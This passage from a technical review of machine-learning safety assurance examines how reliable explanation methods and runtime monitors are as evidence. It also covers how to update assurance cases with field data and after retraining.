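A simple comparison of the disturbed clips with the originals detected the effects of all seven disturbances. Priyadershi and colleagues treat this comparison as correlational evidence, useful for screening. It seems stronger than that, because the disturbances were deliberate changes to the same clips, which makes the comparison a controlled experiment. It shows that fog or rain changes the planned path, but a claim about a chain of causes would still need evidence of the steps in between.

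All the authors work for NVIDIA, which also supplied the driving model and the clips. They state that the scoring does not depend on any NVIDIA product. The causal model's poor results in the pilot also count against the methods they recommend.

### Matching the output to the claim

The table lists the narrowest useful claim for each type of output. Every row assumes that the output has fidelity to the model.

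| Output | Claim it can support | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked feature list (SHAP, DeepLIFT) | These features contributed most to the model's predictions on these data | Another reasonable reference input gives a different ranking |
| Heatmap (saliency, Grad-CAM) | The prediction depended on this region | Changing the region leaves the prediction the same |
| Counterfactual | This change to this input reverses the prediction | The model gives its original answer for the changed input |
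| Concept score (TCAV) | The model is sensitive to this concept | Other examples of the concept give a different score |
| Surrogate model (LIME, decision tree) | A simple rule approximates the model for these inputs | The rule and the model often disagree on similar inputs |
| Influential training examples | These examples pushed the prediction in this direction | Retraining without them does not change it as expected |
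| Written reason from the model | This is a possible cause for investigators to check | Removing the stated cause does not change the model's action |
| Controlled change to the input | This change affects the model's output | Random changes of the same size have as much effect |
| Causal model | This condition leads to this failure through these steps | An experiment contradicts an arrow, or a common cause is missing |

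## When an explanation can be trusted as evidence

An explanation can have the right type of output for a claim and still be inaccurate, late or unreadable. Ward and Habli (2020), in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*, built a GSN argument around these risks. Its top claim is that the model is sufficiently interpretable in its intended context. Developers support it with three claims:

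- **Method.** The method gives the type of explanation needed and is faithful enough to the model.
- **Context.** Explanations reach the right audience, at the right time and in the right setting. A doctor may need one with every diagnosis, while a self-driving car may need to provide one only after an incident.
- **Format.** The audience can understand the explanation.

Context can change what counts as a good explanation. Delseny and colleagues point out that a driver who must suddenly take over from an automated system needs to know its limits and the available actions. Explaining the network's internal logic could delay the driver's response.

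Ward and Habli apply the pattern to a DeepMind system for diagnosing retinal disease. One network turns an eye scan into a map of the tissues, and a second network uses the map to suggest a diagnosis and a referral. Clinicians normally work in the same order, so they can inspect the map before accepting the diagnosis. Ward and Habli consider the map a faithful explanation by definition, because it is a real step in the computation.

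The argument supports only the claim that clinicians can spot errors in the map. If the map is right and the diagnosis is wrong, they cannot see why, because both networks remain opaque. The evidence that clinicians understand the format is also weak, since it consists of the map and the system's structure. A trial could test whether clinicians catch more wrong diagnoses when they see the map.

Most explanation methods analyse a model from the outside, so developers need separate evidence that an explanation is faithful to the model. In 2021, Delseny and colleagues wrote that concrete methods for showing that an explanation is correct were "still lacking".

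### Heatmaps that ignore the model

An explanation of a trained network should change if someone destroys what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this in two ways:

1. **Parameter randomisation.** They replaced the network's learned numbers with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input. At each step they compared the new heatmap with the original.
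2. **Data randomisation.** They shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network could only guess on new images. They compared its heatmaps with those of a properly trained network.

Gradient-based saliency and Grad-CAM passed both tests, but Guided Backprop, a variant of saliency that discards negative gradients, failed. Its heatmaps stayed almost the same even when every layer was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without a trained model.

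Integrated gradients still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers randomised several parts of the network, but the positive and negative scores no longer matched the original ones. A reviewer who looked only at the picture could have mistaken it for a valid explanation.

Failing these tests is a good reason not to use an explanation method to check models, but passing is much weaker evidence in its favour, because a method that produced meaningless patterns from the network's parameters would also pass. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) notes that the result can also depend on how testers randomise the parameters. In its experiments, DeepLIFT, which Jia and colleagues used for their ventilator model, responded to randomisation. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies both tests to object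 detectors, the type of network that SMIRK uses.

### When explanation methods disagree

Two methods can pass these tests and still explain the same prediction differently. In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of participants said they encountered such conflicts in their daily work. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations was below 0.5 (1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship).

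Two explanation methods can disagree without either having failed. Suppose a model uses only a patient's oxygen setting, but sedation always rises and falls with it in the data. One version of SHAP replaces missing features independently and gives the oxygen setting all the credit. Another version infers missing features from the known ones and splits the credit equally, because sedation predicts the oxygen setting. The first version is better evidence about what the model computes, since the second could wrongly suggest that the model uses sedation.

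Sarpong and Commey trace many disagreements to choices like this one, including which reference input to use and which altered inputs to count as similar. They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting such choices. The checklist would help a reviewer understand and repeat an analysis, although a fully documented explanation can still be wrong.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains models so that explanation methods agree more often. This could be counterproductive in an assurance case, because it removes a warning sign without showing that the shared explanation is correct.

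### Finding a shortcut nobody suspected

DeGrave and colleagues were already suspicious of their COVID-19 data when they looked for shortcuts. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues asked whether explanations also help people who have no such suspicion.

The researchers deliberately trained defective models. For example, they pasted a hospital tag onto every hand X-ray of a child who had not reached puberty, so that a network could learn to recognise the tag instead of the bones. Other models learned to rely on stripes or a blurred background. The researchers counted a model as defective if adding the artefact switched more than 85% of its predictions of other classes to the class linked with the artefact, and as sound if it switched at most 10%.

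Saliency maps usually highlighted a visible tag when the researchers tested images that contained it, but they were unreliable for blur. They also raised false alarms. In a dog breed task, the researchers compared the maps with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. The similarity score was 0.76 for the model that ignored the tag and 0.71 for the model that relied on it.

The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier for use. Some participants received a warning about possible artefacts. The table gives the median ratings, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). SmoothGrad averages saliency maps over noisy copies of an image.

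| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Defective model, no warning | Defective model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method was effective without a warning. That seems slightly too harsh, since SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered the median rating of defective models from 4 to 3, though a 3 is not a rejection. Only people who had both a warning and TCAV scores rejected the defective model, and TCAV requires someone to name the suspected concept in advance.

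Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reply that explanations may contain clues that people cannot see. They trained a classifier to predict from an explanation whether a model relied on an artefact, and tested it on models not used in its training. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time with heatmaps, depending on the artefact, and 80% to 89% with influential training examples.

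They also criticise the earlier study's similarity scores. In their own simple test, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the measure for known artefacts, while ideal heatmaps scored 1. This makes the false-alarm figures above hard to interpret but does not affect the ratings people gave.

The classifier learned from 70 defective and 70 sound models for each artefact. Developers looking for an unknown shortcut have no such examples, so the experiment shows that the information is often there, but not that developers could find it in practice.

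### What attribution scores cannot reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more basic limit on methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on reference inputs. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate effects of its features, each feature's score depends only on that feature's own effect.

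An invented example with a single feature shows the problem. Two pedestrian detectors respond only to brightness, and the reference is a black image with brightness 0:

| Brightness | Confidence of detector A | Confidence of detector B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (reference) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 5 (actual image) | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Completeness requires a brightness score of 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 for both detectors. But slightly more light would make A more confident and B less confident, so the score can't be used to tell them apart.

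The theorem extends this to models with many features. Suppose someone uses a feature's score to decide whether a model has a certain behaviour near an input, such as rising confidence. In the worst case,

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1.

Sensitivity is the probability that the test detects the behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the probability that the test reports the behaviour absent when it is absent. Each is measured on the model for which the test does worst. Tossing a coin gives a sensitivity and specificity that add up to 1.

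The result rests on these assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around the input.
- Some reference inputs lie outside the small range that the question is about.
- The possible models are flexible enough to behave in one way near the input and in another way elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks are, but linear models are not.
- The person has only the attribution score and no other information about the model.

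Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on five tabular and three image data sets, because a worst-case theorem does not show how often real explanations mislead. They tested whether an explanation's scores could predict if raising a feature would raise the model's output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every case. Simpler methods, such as the gradient, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. However, the image results concern single pixels, and a reviewer is more likely to ask about a whole region.

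A score near zero therefore does not prove that a model ignores a feature. This matters for the ventilator model, where the low scores for ethnicity, gender and age seemed reassuring. DeepLIFT scores also depend on a reference input, so the team should change these entries in patients' records and check whether the predictions change.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this kind of direct test and calculate how many model runs it needs. For a model whose output never changes by more than its input does, detecting whether a 5% change in ten features can move the output by more than 1% takes about 20,000 runs, with no false alarms and over 90% sensitivity. For a single feature, their formula gives five runs. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, so the test works best for checking a specific suspicion.

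In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) question the requirements themselves. They argue that completeness is too restrictive, so they keep only linearity and build attributions from very simple functions. They also note that researchers have not agreed on what makes an explanation correct. New requirements may avoid this theorem, but developers would still have to show that the resulting scores support their particular claim.

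### Stability depends on the model and the method

Developers may also claim that a model's explanations are stable. Elangovan and Ting argue in their July 2026 position paper, *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, that such a claim is meaningless unless it names the explanation method.

They trained three networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes and compared heatmaps from an early and a late stage of training. They used only the 2,430 test images that all three networks classified correctly at both stages. The table gives the average overlap between the early and late highlighted regions, where 1 means identical regions.

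| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

The most stable network is InceptionV3 under LayerCAM but DenseNet201 under Grad-CAM++, even though both methods are related to Grad-CAM. For COVID-19 images, InceptionV3's overlap falls from 0.720 under LayerCAM to 0.404 under Grad-CAM++. All three networks had an AUC above 0.99, so their diagnostic performance did not reveal these differences.

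Only the top two networks swap places, although Elangovan and Ting describe this as a complete reversal. The choice of measure also seems to matter. When they measured the correlation between early and late heatmaps instead of the overlap, ResNet50V2 was the most stable network under both methods.

A heatmap can also be stable without being faithful. The networks changed between the two stages, so a faithful heatmap may have needed to change too. Guided Backprop could score very well on this kind of comparison because its heatmaps hardly depend on what the network has learned.

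Elangovan and Ting want regulators to require manufacturers of medical AI to name their attribution method before approval. Monitoring after approval would check that hospitals receive explanations from the same method, and any change would require new validation. Otherwise, a manufacturer could report whichever method made its model look most stable, or switch methods after approval.

One objection is that a single well-chosen explanation method should be enough. The reply is that there are no agreed criteria for choosing it. Another objection is that explanations do not matter if the diagnoses remain accurate. The reply is that inconsistent explanations undermine doctors' trust. This second reply is weaker, because doctors should not trust a consistent explanation that is wrong.

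The study covers only two closely related methods and three networks, and no radiologists judged the heatmaps. Still, the proposal to keep the method fixed does not depend much on the exact numbers, because changing the software that produces an explanation changes the evidence even if the model stays the same. Keeping the method fixed would make the evidence traceable, but regulators would still need to check its fidelity.

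### What a certified heatmap guarantees

Stability against small changes in an image is easier to guarantee. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, do this for individual pixels:

1. They make 100 copies of an image and add random noise to each.
2. They produce a heatmap for every copy and mark the highest-scoring pixels, for example the top 30%.
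3. They certify a pixel as important if, allowing for sampling error, it would be in the top group for more than 75% of noisy copies. They certify unimportant pixels in the same way and leave the rest undecided.

With 99.9% confidence, the certified pixels then keep their status under every change to the image smaller than

R = σΦ⁻¹(τ) = 0.15 × 0.674 ≈ 0.10.

Here σ is the amount of noise, τ is the 75% threshold, and Φ⁻¹ converts that threshold into a distance on the normal curve. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values.

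This radius is small. The images have 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each. If these values run from 0 to 1, a change of size 0.10 spread evenly over the image alters each value by about one-fifteenth of a step on the usual 0–255 scale. Fog or a different camera would change the image far more. The guarantee applies to the combined heatmap from the noisy copies, not to the original heatmap.

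The guarantee does not cover fidelity either. Anani and colleagues tested 12 methods on five networks, partly by placing four images in a grid and checking whether the heatmap highlighted the right one. When they applied the gradient and Guided Backprop to the last layer of one network, the heatmaps were among the most robust but located the right image no better than chance. These heatmaps were nearly constant grid patterns, which are stable because they contain little information about the image.

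The researchers therefore tested fidelity separately, by deleting the certified pixels and measuring how far the network's confidence fell. Even this test can mislead, since deleting the grid patterns caused a steep fall too, probably because the deletion itself disrupted the image. Two methods, LRP and RISE, gave the best overall balance of robustness, location and fidelity.

### Whether to rely on explanations

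Developers have better tools than the 2021 white paper described, but these mostly test particular properties of an explanation. Developers can guarantee that a heatmap is stable under tiny changes, and can use the impossibility theorem to recognise claims that attribution scores cannot support. Elangovan and Ting describe a 2025 framework from researchers affiliated with the US Food and Drug Administration for assessing the consistency, plausibility, fidelity and usefulness of explanations. Developers still have no general test for whether a particular explanation is correct.

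One response is to use only models that people can understand directly. This avoids Rudin's objection to surrogate models. Delseny and colleagues raise the same objection about causal models. The approach is most convincing for tabular data with a few meaningful features. It is much harder to apply to camera images, where nobody can write readable rules for recognising every pedestrian. Even for the ventilator task, the readable logistic regression performed worse than the network.

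Calling a model interpretable does not show that its explanations can be trusted either. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents an image classifier designed to reveal which parts of an image it uses, and its developers still checked it with parameter randomisation. They took the large changes in its heatmaps as a sign that the highlighted regions are the ones the model uses, but the test shows only that the heatmaps depend on the learned parameters.

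Some papers treat explanations as corroborating evidence. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, for example, describes them as signals to use alongside other debugging, validation and verification. This is reasonable if the explanation could have counted against the claim it is used to support. If a heatmap of a chest X-ray would highlight the lungs whether or not the network used a shortcut, it adds almost no evidence beyond a good test score. Before seeing an explanation, developers should therefore decide what result would make them doubt the model.

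A third option is to rely on behavioural tests alone. Bilodeau and colleagues come close to this when they recommend defining the question precisely and then querying the model. Such tests measure the behaviour the claim is about and avoid disputes over what a score means. But developers must know what to change and cannot try every combination of features.

DeGrave and colleagues combined an explanation with an experiment when they swapped the text markers that their heatmaps had highlighted. An explanation used this way does not need to be fully reliable, because the experiment supplies the evidence for the claim. Developers still cannot conclude that a model has no shortcuts just because the explanations did not suggest any.

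## Monitoring in operation and updating the case

Tests and explanations describe a model at the time the developers examined it. Once the system is in use, the assurance case can rely on a runtime monitor, such as SMIRK's safety cage, to prevent failures. Records from the field can also provide evidence that the case's assumptions, such as the operational profile, still hold.

A safeguard has to work within a fraction of a second and needs its own measured error rates. Field evidence can be collected over months, but someone has to establish what the correct answers were.

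### Monitors that reject inputs or outputs

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested three monitors on a network that finds the runway in images taken during landing:

- **Domain monitor.** It checks the aircraft's position and attitude against fixed limits, such as a maximum distance of three nautical miles.
- **Out-of-distribution detector.** It measures the image's brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and number of edges. It rejects the image if any of these is more extreme than almost all the training images.
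- **Model monitor.** During development, engineers group the network's internal values for correct detections and draw a box around each group. In use, the monitor rejects a detection whose values fall outside every box.

By a strict standard, the network made errors on 20.2% of 2,212 synthetic test images. The last column below follows from the published figures.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Images rejected although the output was correct | Error rate on the images that remain |
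|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Domain | 23% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Out-of-distribution | 20% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Model | 20% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 48% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

The monitors caught almost half of the errors, but they rejected 41% of all images to do it. Rejecting 41% at random would have caught about 41% of the errors. The domain monitor is meant to enforce the limits, not to predict errors, but Dario and colleagues still conclude that the monitors reject too many images for safety-critical use.

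Results on one kind of disturbance are also weak evidence about performance on another. With mild random noise, the out-of-distribution detector caught every error, but only by rejecting 99.8% of the images. With medium frosted blur, it caught about 16% of the errors.

### Uncertainty estimates

An uncertainty estimate indicates how likely a particular output is to be wrong. The simplest estimate is the network's own confidence score. Engineers can also run several separately trained networks and measure how much their outputs differ. Either way, the monitor raises an alarm when the estimate crosses a threshold.

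Confidence scores have a weakness when the danger is a missed object, because the network gives no score to an object it did not detect. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) studied this problem with CenterPoint, a network that finds road users in laser scans. CenterPoint missed at least one road user in the corridor ahead of the car in 15% of 6,019 test frames. Alarms based on the highest confidence score in each frame had an AUC of 0.436, which is worse than guessing, probably because crowded scenes contain more objects to miss and more to detect confidently. One score per frame is a crude estimate, though, and an ensemble might do better.

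Yatbaz and colleagues' own monitor, TRIM, summarises CenterPoint's internal values over four frames, and a small second network converts the summary into a probability that CenterPoint has missed an object. Its AUC was 0.704. When the threshold was set to catch 95% of the frames with a missed object, TRIM raised false alarms on 76% of the other frames, and a single-frame version did so on 82%. When the threshold was set to catch only half of the frames with a missed object, TRIM still raised false alarms on 24% of the others. Yatbaz and colleagues present it as a supplementary signal that takes little compute, rather than a standalone safeguard.

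### What an alarm is worth

Even a much better monitor can produce mostly false alarms if the condition it looks for is rare. Suppose 1% of 10,000 camera frames are outside the operating domain, and a monitor detects 95% of them but also raises an alarm on 5% of the rest:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the domain | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Inside the domain | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
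| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 alarms, or 16%, are real. At ten frames a second, all 590 would occur within 17 minutes. Braking at every alarm would create a new hazard, and a driver who was only alerted would soon ignore the alarms.

The monitor is informative, since the share of frames outside the domain falls from 1% overall to 0.05% among frames without an alarm. But this does not support a claim that the monitor makes the system safe. Suppose the model fails on half of the frames outside the domain and on 0.1% of those inside it. In 10,000 frames, there would be about 60 failures without the monitor and 12 with it. Nine of those 12 would occur inside the domain, where the monitor is not designed to detect errors.

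The evidence supports the narrower claim that the monitor prevents most failures caused by leaving the domain. This assumes that the car responds safely to an alarm and that the 95% applies to the conditions the car will meet. The grouping of the frames also matters, because all 100 might come from one ten-second drive through fog, and the monitor could miss the whole drive.

### Comparing batches with SafeML

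SafeML is a group of methods that compare the distribution of live data with that of the training data. A typical check works like this:

1. Choose a feature, such as image brightness, and record its values in the training data.
2. Collect a batch of live inputs and record the same feature.
3. Measure the distance between the two sets. The Wasserstein distance is the average amount by which the values in one set must move to match the other. If the training values are 2, 4, 6 and 8 and the live values are 4, 6, 8 and 10, the distance is 2.
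4. Resample the data many times to see how often chance alone produces a distance at least this large.
5. If it rarely does, warn the operator.

This approach is attractive because it doesn't require knowing the correct answers. *Keep your Distance* (2022) cites earlier results in which accuracy fell as the distance grew, so the distance could roughly indicate how much accuracy has been lost. *Q-SafeML* (2025) notes that the German specification DIN SPEC 92005 cites SafeML, but that choosing the threshold remains difficult.

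*Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to single images of traffic signs in a simulated convoy. Its monitor compared each image's colours with those of training images of the predicted sign. In the paper's table of ten cases, the monitor flagged all six misclassified signs and two of the four correctly classified ones. However, the text describes one of the unflagged signs as misclassified, so the count is uncertain, and ten selected cases cannot establish an error rate.

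Part of the problem may be that a single photograph usually has a narrower range of colours than thousands combined, so comparing it with the combined data could flag almost any image. Checking images in batches avoids this, but a warning then comes too late for the first images in the batch. SafeML therefore seems better suited to checking the case's assumptions than to stopping a car.

### A simple backup that takes over

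Engineers can also check the network's actions instead of predicting its errors. In the Simplex architecture, a learned controller normally runs the system, and a monitor switches to a simpler, safer controller when it detects danger. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, ran the two controllers in isolated software environments on one chip, so that a crash or cyberattack on the learned controller should not disable the backup. They tested the design on a balancing pendulum and a small rover, and report that it prevented failures caused by the learned controller.

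The system has to switch controllers while recovery is still possible. For the pendulum, engineers can calculate a set of positions and speeds from which the simple controller is certain to regain balance, and design the system to switch before the pendulum leaves that set.

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan et al., 2026) applies the approach to obstacles on the road. The backup detects objects in laser scans by geometry, without a neural network. It is mathematically guaranteed to detect any obstacle at distance x whose height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. If k were 0.02 and b were 0.1 metres, an obstacle would need to be half a metre tall at 20 metres and 1.1 metres tall at 50 metres. A car that needs 50 metres to stop would therefore not be guaranteed to detect a small child in time, so the guarantee also implies a speed limit.

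An earlier version stopped the car whenever the backup found a dangerous obstacle that the network had missed. The new version first sends the safety constraints to the learned part and requests another plan. The car follows the new plan only if it passes the backup's check, and otherwise takes the backup's own safe action. Bansal and colleagues prove that the chosen action always satisfies the constraints, if three assumptions hold:

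- The check never approves an unsafe action.
- The car starts in a state where a safe action exists, and each safe action leads to another such state.
- The backup operates within its limits, for example on speed.

This supports a stronger claim than an alarm rate does, because the claim does not depend on how often the network fails. The claim is also narrower, because the backup detects only whether an obstacle exists, not what it is. To avoid needless stops, the backup uses the network's estimate of where the lane is. Bansal and colleagues argue that this preserves the guarantee because lane detection and obstacle detection do not depend on each other's outputs. But the two may share sensors, so a reviewer should ask whether the same bad weather could make both fail.

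### Joining test results and runtime detection

A monitor that catches only some failures can still contribute to a quantitative argument. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, use the example of a component that recognises stop signs on German roads. A dangerous failure occurs if it misses a sign without warning the rest of the car. The target is a probability of at most 0.2%, with 99.99% confidence. They limit the probability to

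f(1 − s − d) + s(1 − g).

Here f is the highest miss rate consistent with the test results, and s is the share of use outside the intended scope, such as driving in France. The runtime uncertainty estimate detects at least a share d of in-scope misses, and the car detects a share g of out-of-scope use. Kläs and colleagues assume that the component always fails outside its scope, because nobody can test it on a representative sample of out-of-scope conditions.

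The table shows how each piece of evidence changes the highest acceptable value of f.

| Evidence included so far | Highest acceptable f |
|---|---|
| Test results only | 0.20% |
| Out-of-scope use makes up 0.05% of the total | 0.15% |
| Runtime uncertainty estimate detects at least 30% of misses | 0.21% |
| Satellite positioning detects 49.5% of out-of-scope use | 0.25% |
| Up to 0.1% of test images have wrong labels | 0.15% |

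The 30% comes from an invented test in which the uncertainty estimate detected 85 of 200 misses. That is 42.5%, but the team can count on only 30% at the required confidence. The 49.5% assumes that half of the out-of-scope use takes place abroad and that the car detects 99% of it.

Kläs and colleagues leave advanced out-of-distribution detectors out of the calculation and recommend them only as a last line of defence. Developers can measure how often such a detector raises false alarms on ordinary data, but they have no representative sample of the inputs it is supposed to catch. For the same reason, a real developer would have great difficulty justifying the 95% detection rate in the example with 10,000 frames.

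The formula also ignores false alarms. A component that warned about every image would detect all its misses and satisfy the limit, but it would be useless. The case therefore needs a separate limit on false alarms. Testing can put a confidence level on f and d, but the values of s and g depend partly on expert judgement.

### Checking that the assumptions still hold

In Kläs and colleagues' example, s rises over time as signs and roads change, so somebody has to keep measuring it. If s doubled from 0.05% to 0.1% for a component that had only just met the target, the calculated limit on dangerous failures would rise to about 0.23%, above the target.

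Drift detection compares recent inputs or outputs with earlier ones to find changes of this kind. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of AI in operation, including one of a phishing detector whose monitoring system detected drift within 18 seconds. Another study found that some distance measures give earlier warnings while others build up steadier evidence, so developers should choose one that suits their application.

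A drift alarm signals a change in the inputs, which may not make the model less accurate. The alarm does not identify the cause, which could be a new season or a software fault that scrambles the data. Accuracy can also fall when the inputs have not changed. For example, if a hospital adopts new treatment rules, the correct recommendation may change for the same patient record.

Records with known outcomes are better evidence. Developers can collect them in shadow mode, where the model runs but controls nothing. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) divides the operating domain into situations, such as rain at night, and keeps a separate record of successes and failures for each. If there is a 70% chance that it was raining when the model failed, the failure counts as 0.7 of a failure in rain and 0.3 in dry weather. Each situation also has an uncertainty score of 2/(n + 2) after n observations,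 which falls from 0.2 after eight observations to 0.01 after 198.

An assessor can then see where data is scarce, which a single failure rate would hide. Herd and colleagues applied the method to a detector of people and vehicles and found local weaknesses and gaps in the data. The method assumes a constant failure rate within each situation, and someone still has to decide which outputs were failures.

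Incident reports describe real harm, but they arrive late and omit most near misses. If a car misses a stop sign at an empty junction, nobody may report it. Still, a single well-documented incident can refute a claim that something never happens.

### When a breach should reopen a claim

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, uses safety performance indicators to link field data to the argument. Each indicator has a threshold and is tied to a particular claim, which no longer holds as stated if the threshold is breached. Leading indicators, such as the number of low-confidence classifications, give early warnings, while lagging indicators count outcomes such as accidents.

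Herd, Heinemann and two colleagues automated this link for a network that detects traffic cones in a driving simulator (*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, 2026). The network had found 2,334 of 2,440 cones in tests. In operation, a frame breaches the indicator if the network misses at least half of the nearby cones. The calculated confidence in the performance claim rises slowly while there are no breaches and falls immediately when one occurs.

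The threshold is a poor match for the claim, because a network that missed 40% of the cones in every frame would never breach it. Confidence would keep rising even though the network performed far worse than in the tests. The simulator also supplies the true number of cones, which a real car would have to get from another source.

Confidence recovers after a breach if later frames are good. That may be reasonable for an operator watching trends, but good results in daylight do not repair a weakness at dusk. Suppose a case claims that a detector misses at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres, and fleet data show 12% at dusk. A sound response would be:

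1. Record the model version, the conditions and the data behind the 12%.
2. Mark the 7% claim as unsupported, along with every higher claim that depends on it.
3. Restrict the system to daylight in the meantime.
4. Find out whether the fault lies in the model, the training data or the measurement.
5. Restore the claim only with new evidence, or permanently limit it to daylight.

A system can do part of the checking itself. *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Collins and colleagues, 2018) proposes giving a robot a model of its own parts and a model of the limits under which an authority certified it. If a sensor that should report 20 times a second reports only ten times, the robot can recognise the fault and alert its operator, but it does not recertify itself.

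### How far dynamic cases have come

A dynamic assurance case changes with operational data. Denney and colleagues introduced the idea in 2015, according to Herd and Heinemann. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) surveys several later versions, including some that change the argument automatically when the system detects a hazard. It finds that most of these runtime methods are only weakly linked to the verification results from development.

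Practical use is still limited. Herd and Heinemann's demonstration ran in a simulator, and few of the 44 studies that Nirujan and colleagues reviewed, which include SMIRK's safety case, tested their methods over long periods in real use. The review measures adoption only roughly, because it covered responsible AI in general and the reviewers often disagreed at first about which papers to include. But *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) also leaves the rules for changing a case in response to field evidence to future research.

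Until such rules exist, automatic confidence scores are better used to prompt a review than to decide whether a system may stay in use. A conventional case with named indicators, fixed thresholds and a person responsible for each claim offers much of the same benefit.

### What survives retraining

Developers often respond to a breach by retraining the model, but much of the evidence in the case describes the model as it was before. They then have to work out which parts of the case the change affects. One method, ReASSURE, does this systematically and uses estimated costs to prioritise the evidence that the team must produce again. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote a set of argument templates for Dstl, including one for changes. It requires developers to argue that the agreed changes are adequate and will be implemented and deployed correctly. In medicine, regulators can approve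 some planned changes in advance.

The table assumes that the developers retrain the model for the same task and the same operating domain.

| Evidence | Can the team reuse it? | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis and safety requirements | Usually | The breach did not reveal a new hazard or a requirement that was too weak |
| Verification data | Sometimes | The developers did not use it to design or choose the new model, and it still matches real use |
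| Test results and failure rates | No | They describe the old model |
| Robustness proofs | No | They apply to the old model's learned numbers |
| Explanations | No | The new model may rely on different features |
| Error rates of a monitor that reads internal values | No | The new model's internal values differ |
| Error rates of a monitor that reads only inputs | Partly | False alarm rates on the same data still hold if the monitor is unchanged, but the new model may fail on different inputs |
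| Proof for a separate backup | Usually | The backup and its assumptions are unchanged, including any about the learned part |
| Whole-system tests | Rarely | The new model may change the system's behaviour, even in scenarios it passed before |
| Field data on operating conditions | Usually | The conditions have not changed since |

When developers retrain a model, they may need to retrain its monitor too. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes how an alarm can lead developers to update the model, the detector and the safety case together. If they add images of fog to the model's training data but keep the old detector, the detector may still reject foggy images that the new model can handle.

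Old field recordings that the developers kept out of the retraining are especially useful, because the team can run the new model on them and compare it with the old one case by case. This comparison can reveal new errors even when the total falls. For example, if the old model made 50 errors and the new one makes 40, the new model might have fixed 35 old errors and introduced 25 new ones, some of them more dangerous.

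Recordings are less informative when the model controls the vehicle. A new model might brake earlier or steer differently and encounter situations that the old one never did, so the team also needs new simulations or track tests. Years of safe operation with the old model can support some prior confidence in the new one, as in conservative Bayesian inference, but only if the developers can show that the two are similar in the ways that matter for safety.

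## Weighing the evidence as a whole

An assurance package may contain test results, explanations and monitoring records, each supporting a narrow claim. The assessor has to decide whether they jointly justify the top claim, for example that a car is acceptably safe on the roads where it will drive.

### From the cause of a failure to the harm

*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) sorts evidence using the chain of events behind a failure. First, a cause such as a gap in the training data leaves a weakness in the model. In use, some input exposes the weakness and the model gives a wrong output, which can cause harm if later checks do not catch it.

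| Category of evidence | Examples | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Measured failure rate | Tests of the whole ML component on a representative sample | Nobody knows exactly how often each input will occur |
| 2. Effects of the model's weaknesses | Distribution of errors, robustness tests, heatmaps | The measured property must have a real link to dangerous failures |
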